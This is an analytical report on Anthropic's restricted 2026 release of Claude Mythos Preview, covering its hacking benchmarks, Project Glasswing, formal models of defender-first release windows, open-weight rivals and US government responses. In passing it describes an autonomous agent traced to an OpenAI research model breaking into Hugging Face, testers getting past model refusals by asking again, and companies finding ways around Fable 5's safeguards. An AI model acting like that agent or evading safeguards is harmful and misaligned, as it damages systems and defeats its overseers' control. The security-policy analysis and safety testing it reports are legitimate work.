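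Anthropic acknowledged that it had not known how much risk the early versions posed when it first deployed them. It concluded that the review had included too few long tasks, and that a 24-hour limit had encouraged testers to look for blatant failures. A few people working for a day are unlikely to find faults that appear once in many thousands of sessions. Several weeks of monitored use by staff revealed them, which is a practical argument for a period of internal use before release.

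Anthropic attributed its decision to withhold the model largely to the model's skill at hacking rather than to these incidents. With little human help, Mythos Preview could find zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to a program's own developers) in major operating systems and web browsers, and often work out how to exploit them.

### How far ahead the model was

Anthropic compared Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.6, its best earlier model.

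| Test | Task | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Reproduce known flaws in real software from a short description | 67% | 83% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix real problems in software projects | 80.8% | 93.9% |
| SWE-bench Pro | Fix harder problems of the same kind | 53.4% | 77.8% |
| USAMO 2026 | Solve problems from the US mathematics olympiad | 42.3% | 97.6% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | Answer expert questions in many subjects | 40.0% | 56.8% |
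| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 91.3% | 94.5% |

The CyberGym scores understate the change, because recognising a flaw is easier than turning it into a working attack. Opus 4.6 had found flaws in version 147 of the Firefox browser, but had exploited them only twice in several hundred attempts. In a later test, Mythos Preview exploited them reliably, and could use four different flaws where Opus 4.6 could use one. Anthropic had removed some of the browser's defences for this test, so the result does not mean the model could take over an ordinary user's computer.

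Outside testers found similar strengths and some limits. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a company's network that would take an expert more than ten hours. It could not complete another simulation based on industrial equipment, and it found no new way out of a sealed, properly configured computer with up-to-date software. The simulated networks had no active defenders. Anthropic concluded that the model could attack small, poorly protected company networks by itself.

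### A judgment outside the written rules

Anthropic states in a footnote that its decision not to release the model publicly "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". It had also concluded that catastrophic risk from the model was low. Its own safety framework therefore allowed it to sell Mythos Preview to anyone.

The company had assessed four dangers under the policy. It judged the risk of the model helping someone make known chemical or biological weapons to be very low but not negligible. It thought the risk from new kinds of weapon would be low even if the model went on general sale, though it had substantial uncertainty about this. It rated the risk of the model acting against its developers' wishes as very low, but higher than for earlier models. It concluded that the model fell short of the policy's threshold for automating AI research, but with less confidence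 than for any previous model.

None of the four covers customers using a model to hack. The policy also uses "catastrophic" for the most extreme harms, such as threats to humanity's existence or the destabilisation of global systems. Criminals could use a model to shut down dozens of hospitals without causing a catastrophe in this sense. Anthropic's separate framework for legal compliance sets a much lower bar of more than 50 deaths in one incident or $1 billion in damage, which a serious cyberattack could plausibly reach.

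Anthropic deserves credit for the decision, because no rule forced it to give up the sales. Its rules didn't cover hacking, but its managers acted on the evidence anyway. A year earlier, OpenAI, whose rules didn't cover sycophancy, had launched its GPT-4o update despite some testers' unease.

However, Anthropic relied on judgment and had not set an acceptable level of risk from hacking in advance, as the strong reading of "safety first" requires. It therefore had no written test for when to stop withholding the model. The same managers could reverse the decision whenever they thought their safeguards were good enough, and outsiders would have no agreed standard for checking their judgment.

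The timing also fit the argument about competition that Anthropic had just adopted. Mythos Preview was not advanced enough to trigger the company's promise to delay models when it was ahead of its competitors, but Anthropic was ahead. In June it predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within six to twelve months, so it could wait a few months without losing its lead.

### Project Glasswing

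Anthropic called the restricted release Project Glasswing. It was meant to let selected defenders use the model before most attackers had anything similar. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), lists eleven partners, including the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, the chipmaker NVIDIA, the bank JPMorganChase, the security firm CrowdStrike and the non-profit Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software received access.

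Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million in free use, or about $2 million each if shared equally. After that they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, a token being a short piece of text. Anthropic also gave $4 million to groups that support open-source software, whose code anyone can inspect and volunteers often maintain. Participants could use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic monitored for misuse but did not block suspicious requests, because a defender testing a flaw may send the same request as an attacker.

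The model found a flaw that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. An attacker could have used it to remotely crash any machine running the system. The model found another flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tools had tested five million times without detecting the problem.

By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's update on *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, had found 400 of these. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws of all kinds in a new version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

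Anthropic's separate scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects gives some idea of how reliable such counts are. Mythos Preview rated 6,202 of the flaws it found there as high or critical. Human reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of them. About 91% were real, but only 62% were as serious as the model had estimated. Anthropic published no similar breakdown for the partners' 10,000.

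Finding flaws soon became much faster than fixing them. By late May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the open-source projects, and the maintainers had fixed 75 of them. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down. Whether the window protected anyone depends largely on how quickly the fixes reached users.

### Safety, publicity or computing power

Anthropic said it withheld the model for safety, and both the test results and the plan it published in April support this. In the plan, Anthropic said it hoped to offer models of this class to everyone once it could detect and block their most dangerous outputs, and that it would first try the new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model. The condition was vague, but because Anthropic stated it in advance, outsiders could compare it with what the company did later.

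Sceptics thought Anthropic wanted publicity, since a model that is supposedly too dangerous to sell attracts more attention than one that is merely better than the last. PRmoment's *Communications lessons from Mythos on power, control and risk*, an article for public relations professionals, points out that limited access can make a product seem more important and its maker more responsible. But limited access can also backfire. Anthropic investigated reports that people had used Mythos without permission, and those reports were more embarrassing because the company's message had been about control.

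Anthropic could not have kept quiet about the model as it had in 2022, because Fortune had revealed in March, after a data leak, that the model existed. There is also good evidence that the danger Anthropic described was real. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks from start to finish. This evidence doesn't show why Anthropic held the model back, since a true warning can also be good publicity.

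Ben Thompson of Stratechery sympathised with the cynics but accepted that the cautious rollout was justified. He thinks Anthropic sincerely believes its safety arguments and that its policies are also "great for business". If he is right, the company could have been both sincere and self-interested. A more useful test is how it acts when safety and profit conflict, though those cases are hard to identify from outside.

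The decision would be weakest as a costly signal if Anthropic held the model back because it was short of computing power. Adepu reports in *Claude Mythos Delay Sparks Debate on Compute Limits and AI Safety Concerns* that OpenAI, a competitor with an obvious interest in saying so, told investors this was the reason for the delay. Anthropic, which had just as strong an interest in denying it, said through a spokesperson that "Compute is not a constraint", in a statement quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

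Amodei's figures suggest that capacity was tight. In a Bloomberg interview, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), he said that Anthropic had planned for its computing needs to grow tenfold in a year, but that revenue had more than tripled in the first quarter. Tenfold growth in a year is about 1.8-fold a quarter. If demand for computing rose in line with revenue, it was at least two-thirds higher by the end of March than such a plan would have allowed for. He said that more capacity was available but "might just take a month or two" to obtain.

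Anthropic charged five times as much for Mythos Preview as it later did for Claude Opus 4.8, which fits this account. A high price may mean that a model is expensive to run, but it may equally mean that customers will pay a lot for it. According to a summary of the same interview, Amodei said that withholding the model had hurt Anthropic commercially. That would be true only to the extent that the company had the capacity to sell more.

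The three explanations lead to different expectations about what Anthropic would do next.

| Main motive | What Anthropic would probably do next | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Release similar abilities with the dangerous uses blocked, and keep an unblocked version for vetted users | A public release with weak safeguards |
| Publicity | Start selling while public interest was high | Long restrictions after the attention had faded |
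| Lack of computing power | Sell to everyone once the model was cheaper to run or capacity had grown | Limits on what customers could do, rather than how much they could use |

### What the June release showed

Anthropic released the next generation in two forms on 9 June, nine weeks after the April announcement. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that both were the same underlying model, sold at the same price. Fable 5 was for everyone and used programs called classifiers to detect dangerous requests. If a classifier detected a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, the weaker Opus 4.8 answered it instead. Anthropic removed the hacking safeguards from Mythos 5 and released it only to Glasswing's vetted partners, with a similar programme for selected biologists to follow.

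This arrangement is hard to explain by a shortage of computing power. A company that simply lacked capacity would raise its prices or limit each customer's use. It would have no reason to sell Fable 5 to the public while withholding Mythos 5, which was no more expensive. The arrangement closely matches the plan Anthropic had announced in April.

The safeguards also inconvenienced paying customers. Anthropic admitted that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests, and for the time being they diverted most questions about biology and chemistry. They affected fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but a biologist would have found Fable 5 little better than the older model for much of their work. A company seeking only attention could have used much lighter restrictions.

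Capacity did affect the release in other ways. Anthropic priced Mythos 5 and Fable 5 at 60% less than Mythos Preview, charging $10 for a million input tokens and $50 for a million output tokens. Anthropic included Fable 5 in its ordinary subscriptions for only two weeks, and said it would extend this period "if capacity allows", so even in June it was unsure it could serve everyone who wanted the model. In April it probably could not have offered the more expensive Mythos Preview to all its subscribers, even if it had considered the model safe. It might still have sold the model widely to businesses at a high price.

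The safety explanation has its own weakness, which is the timing. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) said that a general release would need highly robust safeguards, which neither the company nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. A week later the company declared its safeguards robust enough, and nobody outside it could see what had changed in between. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026), published in Fortune, reported that Anthropic had confidentially filed paperwork for a stock market listing just over a week before the launch. A company preparing to sell shares has a strong reason to put its best product on sale.

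An innocent explanation could reconcile the statements. On 2 June Anthropic said the difficulty was making safeguards both strong and precise. The safeguards it released were deliberately imprecise, so it may have decided to accept more false alarms instead of waiting for better classifiers. Dianne Na Penn, an Anthropic product manager, told Nolan the company released the model because it felt more confident in its guardrails, and had wanted to make it available safely "as soon as we could".

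Testing partly supported that confidence. In more than 1,000 hours, outsiders competing for rewards found no universal jailbreak, a method of getting round all the safeguards at once. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief trial, and Anthropic conceded that preventing them completely was probably impossible. Three days after the launch, Anthropic suspended both models in response to a US government order.

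Some of the other restrictions also served Anthropic's commercial interests. It began keeping all customers' Mythos-class traffic for 30 days, even for businesses whose traffic it had promised not to keep. It said that it needed the data to detect attacks and would not train new models on it. Thompson doubted that Anthropic would keep to the limit on training, because records of real use are so valuable for that purpose. Anthropic had also secretly made Fable 5 perform worse when users asked for help building advanced language models. After complaints, it began openly sending these requests to Opus 4.8 instead.

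The evidence favours safety as the main reason Anthropic restricted who could use the model and for what. Limited computing power may have reduced the revenue Anthropic gave up and influenced when it lifted the restrictions. Publicity was at least a welcome result. Because nobody outside the company knows how many more customers it could have served, the April decision is weaker evidence of sacrifice than Anthropic's admirers suppose, but it is still reasonable evidence that Anthropic took the danger seriously.

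### The first official reactions

On the day of the announcement, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met the heads of large banks at the Treasury to warn them about Mythos and similar models, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Yale Journal on Regulation's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings* puts the number of chief executives at five. Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, later confirmed the meeting on television and said the bankers had already been in town for other meetings, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026).

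Other parts of the government wanted to use the model even though the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military use of Claude. By mid-April the White House was discussing terms with the company, and Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) found that even officials who disliked Anthropic thought its tools could help national security. Officials could take the model seriously without trusting its maker. At the end of April, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Congress that an "ideological lunatic" ran the company.

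Officials also began to claim a say in who else could have the model. The White House objected when Anthropic proposed adding about 70 organisations, according to Security Boulevard's *White House Pushes Back Against Anthropic’s Mythos Expansion* (2026). Axios relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the government's concern was a lack of computing power, which prompted Anthropic's denial. After several weeks of work with the government and others, Anthropic announced on 2 June that it would add about 150 organisations, more than twice as many as it first proposed.

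Foreign governments were less involved. The UK's AI Security Institute had access to the model for testing, and the European Union was reportedly in talks with Anthropic about the implications for banks and critical infrastructure. All eleven partners Anthropic named in April were American, but the organisations it added in June came from more than 15 countries and included suppliers of power, water and healthcare.

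## Whom withholding delays: two formal models and the record so far

Withholding a model makes people safer only if it delays attackers more than defenders. Two papers from 2026 model this problem for hacking, where the same skills are useful to both sides. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, ask how long defenders should have a new model to themselves. Commey asks what happens if attackers can get something similar elsewhere. Enough time has passed since Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 to compare both formal models with events.

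### A head start for defenders

Someone who finds a flaw in a program usually tells its developer privately and waits about 90 days before publishing the details. This gives the developer time to fix the flaw, but it works less well when AI lets attackers find the same flaw. Landolt and colleagues therefore look at an earlier decision, the AI laboratory's choice of when defenders and attackers each get a better model.

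The formal model is a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the others respond. The laboratory moves first and chooses a window, the number of weeks during which defenders have the new AI model and attackers have only the previous one. A window of zero is a public release. The laboratory can also withhold the new model from both attackers and defenders. An attacker and a defender then race over up to three software flaws for 48 weeks.

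The defender must find the flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it, and wait for users to install it. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit. Once a patch is out, the attacker can also compare the old and new versions of the program to see what the patch fixed. Each player attempts one step a week, and a better model raises the chance of success. A step that succeeds with probability κ each week takes 1/κ weeks on average. The table applies this to a single flaw, using the paper's average rates for Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview.

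| Who has Mythos Preview | Attacker has an exploit after | Defender ships a patch after |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (both use Opus 4.6) | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Only the defender | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

Giving both sides the better model doubles the attacker's lead from about 1.5 weeks to 3, while giving it only to the defender puts the defender 1.5 weeks ahead. Attackers can still do some damage in that case because users then take another nine weeks to install the patch, a figure Landolt and colleagues base on industry data.

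The full game gives a similar result. If both sides have Mythos Preview, the defender's losses are equivalent to about 13 weeks of attacks on an unprotected system, compared with about 14 weeks if both have GPT-4o, a much weaker model. A better model therefore hardly helps the defender when the attacker has it too. If only the defender has Mythos Preview, the losses fall to about 9.5 weeks. A 24-week window of defender-only access achieves most of that reduction, and is the laboratory's best choice once the game includes the cost of delay.

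### What the estimates rest on

Nobody has measured how often a model completes each of these steps in a week, so Landolt and colleagues had GPT-5.1 estimate the rates. It played five experts, including a malware specialist and a compliance officer, and based its estimates on benchmark results and developers' system cards. The researchers then varied the rates at random, within limits set by how much the five estimates differed, and solved the game 150 times for each of four successive model releases. A defender-first window was the best choice in 80% to 95% of these runs, depending on the release, and the share was highest for Mythos Preview.

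The draws show only that the conclusion holds under modest changes to the estimates. Those percentages are not the probability that a window is best in the real world. Five characters played by one model probably share its mistakes, so the true uncertainty could be much larger than their disagreement suggests.

The estimates also matter more than the paper suggests by emphasizing the defender's longer path. At the estimated rates for GPT-4o, the defender would ship a patch after about 35 weeks and the attacker would need 39. The attacker gets ahead only with later models. When both sides have Mythos Preview, the attacker's lead depends on GPT-5.1's estimate that the weekly chance of writing an exploit rose from 0.14 to 0.26. If that chance had stayed at 0.14, the two sides would finish at almost the same time.

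Landolt and colleagues had no public figures for what a delay costs a laboratory, so they chose a cost at which the decision was not obvious. For Mythos Preview, some window was best at every cost they tried, but the best length varied with the cost, and it fell from 24 weeks to 12 when the players raced over one flaw instead of two. The paper therefore supports giving defenders a head start, but a company can't use it to decide how many weeks to wait.

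Its most important simplification is to assume that attackers stay a generation behind for the whole window, with no rival releasing a similar model and nobody stealing the weights.

### When attackers have other routes

Commey drops that assumption. A well-funded attacker might steal a model, buy access through an intermediary, train a copy on its answers, or use a foreign competitor's version. A small hospital or a volunteer programmer may not be able to do any of these things. Commey gives each group a substitute rate, λ, which measures how quickly it obtains an adequate alternative. The average wait is 1/λ years, and the chance that a group still has no substitute after t years is

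e^(−λt)

Restriction gives sophisticated adversaries an advantage in access exactly when they gain access at a higher rate than defenders. On average, they then have the capability for longer than defenders, even if later years count for less. Commey's baseline meets this condition.

| | Sophisticated adversaries | Defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Substitute rate per year | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Average wait | 1.05 years | 1.43 years |
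| Chance of having a substitute after one year | 61% | 50% |
| Share of the capability's value that release would still add | 39% | 50% |

The last row follows from the one above it, because release adds nothing for a group that already has a substitute. By this measure, releasing the model would help defenders more than sophisticated adversaries, assuming it is equally useful to both. In Commey's baseline, the model is slightly more useful to adversaries, and the two gains are nearly equal, at 0.43 and 0.47.

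Commey chose the rates as illustrations, and other rates reverse the result. If the rate were 0.2 for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders, release would add 82% of the capability's value for adversaries and 22% for defenders, so withholding would delay adversaries more than defenders.

Release can be a mistake even at the baseline rates because of opportunistic attackers, who would misuse an easily obtained model but would not go to much trouble to get one. They have almost no substitutes, so release gives them nearly the whole capability. If a unit of capability prevents as much harm in defenders' hands as it causes in sophisticated adversaries' hands, then with equal usefulness, release brings a net benefit of 0.50 − 0.39, or 0.11. That benefit disappears if opportunists do more than about 11% as much harm per unit as sophisticated adversaries do.

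Commey uses "release" to mean publishing open weights, so releasing a model also has a one-time downside, because nobody can recall it. This downside matters less for hosted models such as Anthropic's.

With all these factors included, a defender-first window is the best policy in Commey's baseline. It narrowly beats publishing the weights immediately with safeguards, and does much better than restricting the model permanently. But the result depends heavily on the inputs. Across 2,048 other combinations of inputs, immediate publication with safeguards came first in 44%, the window in 31% and permanent restriction in 18%. These percentages describe only the combinations Commey tried, not how likely each policy is to be best.

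The window works only if the chosen defenders put protection in place before it ends and before adversaries find a substitute. If defenders deploy protection at a rate of μ a year and the window lasts τ years, the chance of this is

μ / (μ + λ_S) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ))

where λ_S is the adversaries' substitute rate. Commey sets μ at 2.5, so defenders take about five months on average. A six-month window then succeeds 60% of the time. Extending it to a year raises the figure to 70%, but doubling the defenders' speed raises it to 80%. At these rates, a laboratory would do more good by helping defenders work faster than by making them wait longer for a public release.

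### How quickly similar models appeared

How long Mythos Preview stayed ahead depends on what counts as a substitute for it. Within weeks, two studies suggested that small open models could reproduce most of the flaw analyses Anthropic had publicised, according to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*. But a model that can analyse a flaw may still need human help to break into a network.

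The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests that harder skill with a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in three of ten attempts, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*.

OpenAI nearly matched this the same month. GPT-5.5 finished the attack in two of ten attempts, a result that Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, cites in the opinion article *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that sceptics also pointed out that GPT-5.5 was level with Mythos Preview on a range of cybersecurity tests. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had outscored Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits, though SC Media reported that OpenAI kept its strongest defensive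 abilities for vetted users.

Anthropic's lead over other closed models lasted only weeks. Attackers did not necessarily gain a substitute, because OpenAI still controlled access to its models. Open-weight models took longer to catch up.

In June, the Chinese company Z.ai published GLM-5.2, then the best open-weight model for hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found it comparable to Claude Opus 4.6 on short tasks and to Opus 4.5 on simulated attacks. Drew Dennison, a co-founder of the security company Semgrep, told SC Media that GLM-5.2 had beaten Anthropic's coding tool at detecting one type of flaw, but that open-weight models still lacked Mythos's most consequential abilities.

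Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July, less than four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. AISI and CAISI, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the model together. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 finished the simulated company attack once in ten attempts. It completed 17 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. It did not take full control of the target program in any of 41 exploit-writing tasks, while the best models did so in 20 on average. An attacker willing to try repeatedly could get some of Mythos Preview's abilities from Kimi K3, but not its reliability or its skill with difficult exploits.

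Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* supports the estimate of a few months. At the end of 2025, no publicly evaluated model could solve any of the long attack scenarios in one of the paper's tests. Closed models began to solve some in early 2026, and Kimi K3 has since done so too.

GLM-5.3, which came out about five months after Anthropic's announcement, was probably the first open-weight model with a strong claim to match Mythos Preview. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, judged that it had crossed the same threshold. He cites an experiment in which Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from any Firefox user who visited it.

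The evidence is firmer for Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published in November. It performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on three new simulated attacks, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June, was only a modest improvement on Mythos Preview in cybersecurity tests. Anyone with enough computing power could therefore download a comparable model five to seven months after the April announcement, depending on which evidence one accepts.

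That is faster than Commey's baseline, in which sophisticated adversaries wait just over a year on average. But defenders could download Kimi K3.1 Pro on the same day as attackers. Commey treats the two groups' waiting times as independent, which they are not when both groups are waiting for the same model. Once the weights are public, any advantage comes from having the equipment and staff to use them.

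The lag in months also differs from the gap in ability, which matters most in Landolt and colleagues' game. The middle of AISI's range for the lag fell from eight months in 2025 to 5.5 in July 2026. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that AISI also cut its estimate of how long cyber capabilities take to double, from eight months to 4.7. At those rates, the lag went from one doubling to about 1.2, so open-weight models may be just as far behind in ability as they were in 2025. But users still need weeks to install a patch, however quickly models improve, so a shorter lag leaves defenders with less time.

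### Safeguards that delay the wrong people

An incident in July 2026 illustrates Commey's concern about defenders. An autonomous agent broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI later traced the attack mainly to one of its own internal research models. The response team tried to use commercial models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. The models refused because the records contained real attack commands, so the team ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers. Safeguards on commercial models caused this problem, rather than a decision to withhold a model, but either can leave a defender without help during an attack.

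Safeguards on open-weight models have been much less of an obstacle to attackers. Commey's baseline assumes that they prevent 62% of opportunistic misuse. But in AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro refused only a few tasks, and testers got past those refusals by asking again. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write exploits or attack networks. Opportunists may give up more easily than professional testers, but 62% looks optimistic for hacking. A lower figure would weaken the case for publishing the weights and strengthen the case for a window.

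### How much was fixed in the meantime

Anthropic's public record of the flaws its models have found in open-source software is the best evidence of how defenders used the time. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) preserves the first figures, from May, and Anthropic (2026) published newer ones in November.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
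| Flaws reported to software projects | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported flaws not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between these dates, projects patched about 23 flaws a week while Anthropic reported about 149. The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, from 6% to 12%, but the number of unpatched flaws tripled. At that rate of patching, the projects would need almost four years to clear the existing backlog, even if Anthropic reported no more flaws.

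Many more possible flaws had not reached the projects. By November, Anthropic's models had identified nearly 38,000 candidates, and outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them. About 94% of those were real. Anthropic says human review limits how quickly it can report flaws, and that it has confirmed many it has not yet had the capacity to report.

These totals probably make the danger look greater than it is. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that Claude rated 91.5% of flaws high or critical, while the software's maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3% of the same flaws. Garrity, who works for a security company, also could not reconcile Anthropic's figures. In September, Anthropic's dashboard counted 421 patched flaws, but its detailed ledger showed only 202. In 18 cases, somebody had fixed the flaw before Anthropic reported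 it, which suggests that others were finding some of the same flaws.

The record also leaves out most of the work Anthropic's partners did on their own products. Mozilla made 271 fixes in one version of Firefox, more than twice the total for all the open-source projects in Anthropic's record by late May. Mozilla has paid security staff, whereas many open-source projects rely on volunteers, so the head start helped some defenders much more than others.

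A patch also protects only the people who install it. Arghire (2026) reports in *GitLab Vulnerability Exploited One Day After Disclosure* that in September, attackers began exploiting a critical flaw in GitLab, a platform that companies use to store and develop code, one day after the flaw was disclosed. In Landolt and colleagues' model, only about a ninth of users have installed a patch after a week.

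### Did the delay prevent a disaster?

Lambert argued in early October that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos's weights in April. GLM-5.3 had been available for more than a month, and he saw little public evidence of harm. A wave of critical flaws and reported hacks followed, which some people called "Black October". By the end of the month, he still largely held his view but was nervous about it, and thought "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive and turbulent period.

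Neither the quiet month nor the wave of attacks settles the question. Defenders had five months to prepare before GLM-5.3 appeared, so its release doesn't show what would have happened after a release in April. Lambert doesn't trace the October hacks to open-weight models, and more flaws could have come to light because more defenders were looking for them. A fair test would have to identify which tools the attackers used and whether they exploited flaws that Mythos Preview had helped others to fix.

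Krikorian argues that defenders most lack the capacity to check and fix flaws. Similarly, when Landolt and colleagues varied each ability in their model, the speed of writing and testing patches had the greatest effect on whether attacks succeeded. Yet Anthropic had offered up to 25 times as much in free use of Mythos Preview as in donations to open-source security groups. Participants could also use the model to write patches, but they still needed people to review them.

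Commey recommends tying the end of a defender-first window to results, such as the number of tested patches and the share of important open-source software they cover. Anthropic instead made wider release depend on its own safeguards. This is reasonable as long as the safeguards work, because the public version then gives attackers little help with unpatched flaws. But those flaws become more dangerous once attackers can download a comparable model without effective safeguards, and Anthropic does not control when that happens.

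## Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, summer 2026: whether restraint earned governments' trust

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from every customer. Two weeks later it asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to a few companies that officials had approved. Anthropic got the harsher treatment even though it had kept Mythos Preview from the public in April, while OpenAI was selling GPT-5.5 to anyone who wanted it. GPT-5.5 had almost matched Mythos Preview in a simulated attack. But Anthropic also had a bitter quarrel with the Pentagon, which had begun before the public had heard of Mythos.

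| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models | OpenAI is already showing the model to officials |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department imposes export controls, and Anthropic suspends both models for everyone | |
| 26 June | More than 100 US organisations may use Mythos 5 again | OpenAI starts a preview for about 20 companies |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the controls | |
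| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide | |
| 9 July | | OpenAI releases the model to everyone |

### The quarrel with the Pentagon

Anthropic's contracts with the military prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to require AI suppliers to accept any lawful use. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes the following dates from a court's opinion. On 24 February, Hegseth gave Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, three days to agree, and Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March, Hegseth formally declared that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply-chain risk. Three days later, the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. OpenAI and xAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms,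 according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic's request for relief from defence department's advance*.

In court in May, the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, suggested that trust was the main issue and warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines". Anthropic's lawyer replied that a government that did not trust the model could simply stop buying it, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

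The courts have since disagreed. In August, Judge Rita Lin ruled a parallel designation unlawful. She noted that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic, which did not fit "a genuine fear that Anthropic is a saboteur", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the main designation two to one. The majority found enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved dispute could make it unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, argued that a supplier that openly enforces its own restrictions does not pose the kind of risk the law covers. Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed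 Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the full court to rehear the case.

As a military buyer, the Pentagon wanted a supplier that would carry out any lawful order. Release decisions depend on a different kind of trust, because a safety regulator wants a developer that will refuse to sell something dangerous. A company that acts on its own principles may therefore reassure one part of a government and alarm another.

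### The executive order of 2 June

On 2 June President Trump signed an order on advanced AI and cybersecurity, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It directs the National Security Agency to use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models". Agencies had 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before even a restricted release to other trusted partners. The developer could also work with officials to choose those partners. An earlier draft reportedly set the period at 90 days, but the administration shortened it after lobbying, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

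The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. But it leaves agencies' existing legal powers unchanged, including the Commerce Department's power to control exports.

The plan looked a lot like Project Glasswing, in which selected defenders got Mythos Preview first. Anthropic may have influenced the plan. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, says Anthropic had worked with several agencies for ten weeks as they developed the order's approach. That work would have begun about two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

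### Three days on sale

Anthropic launched Fable 5 a week after the order. It had given the government a preview and cooperated on reducing risks, according to the law firm HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). But relations were already strained. A couple of weeks before the suspension, officials had threatened Anthropic with export controls because Mythos was available to a foreign telecommunications company that, according to the White House, had ties to the Chinese Communist Party. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that Anthropic had revoked the company's access without needing the threat.

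On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon's researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also contacted officials. An Anthropic source said that at 1 p.m. on Friday the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down.

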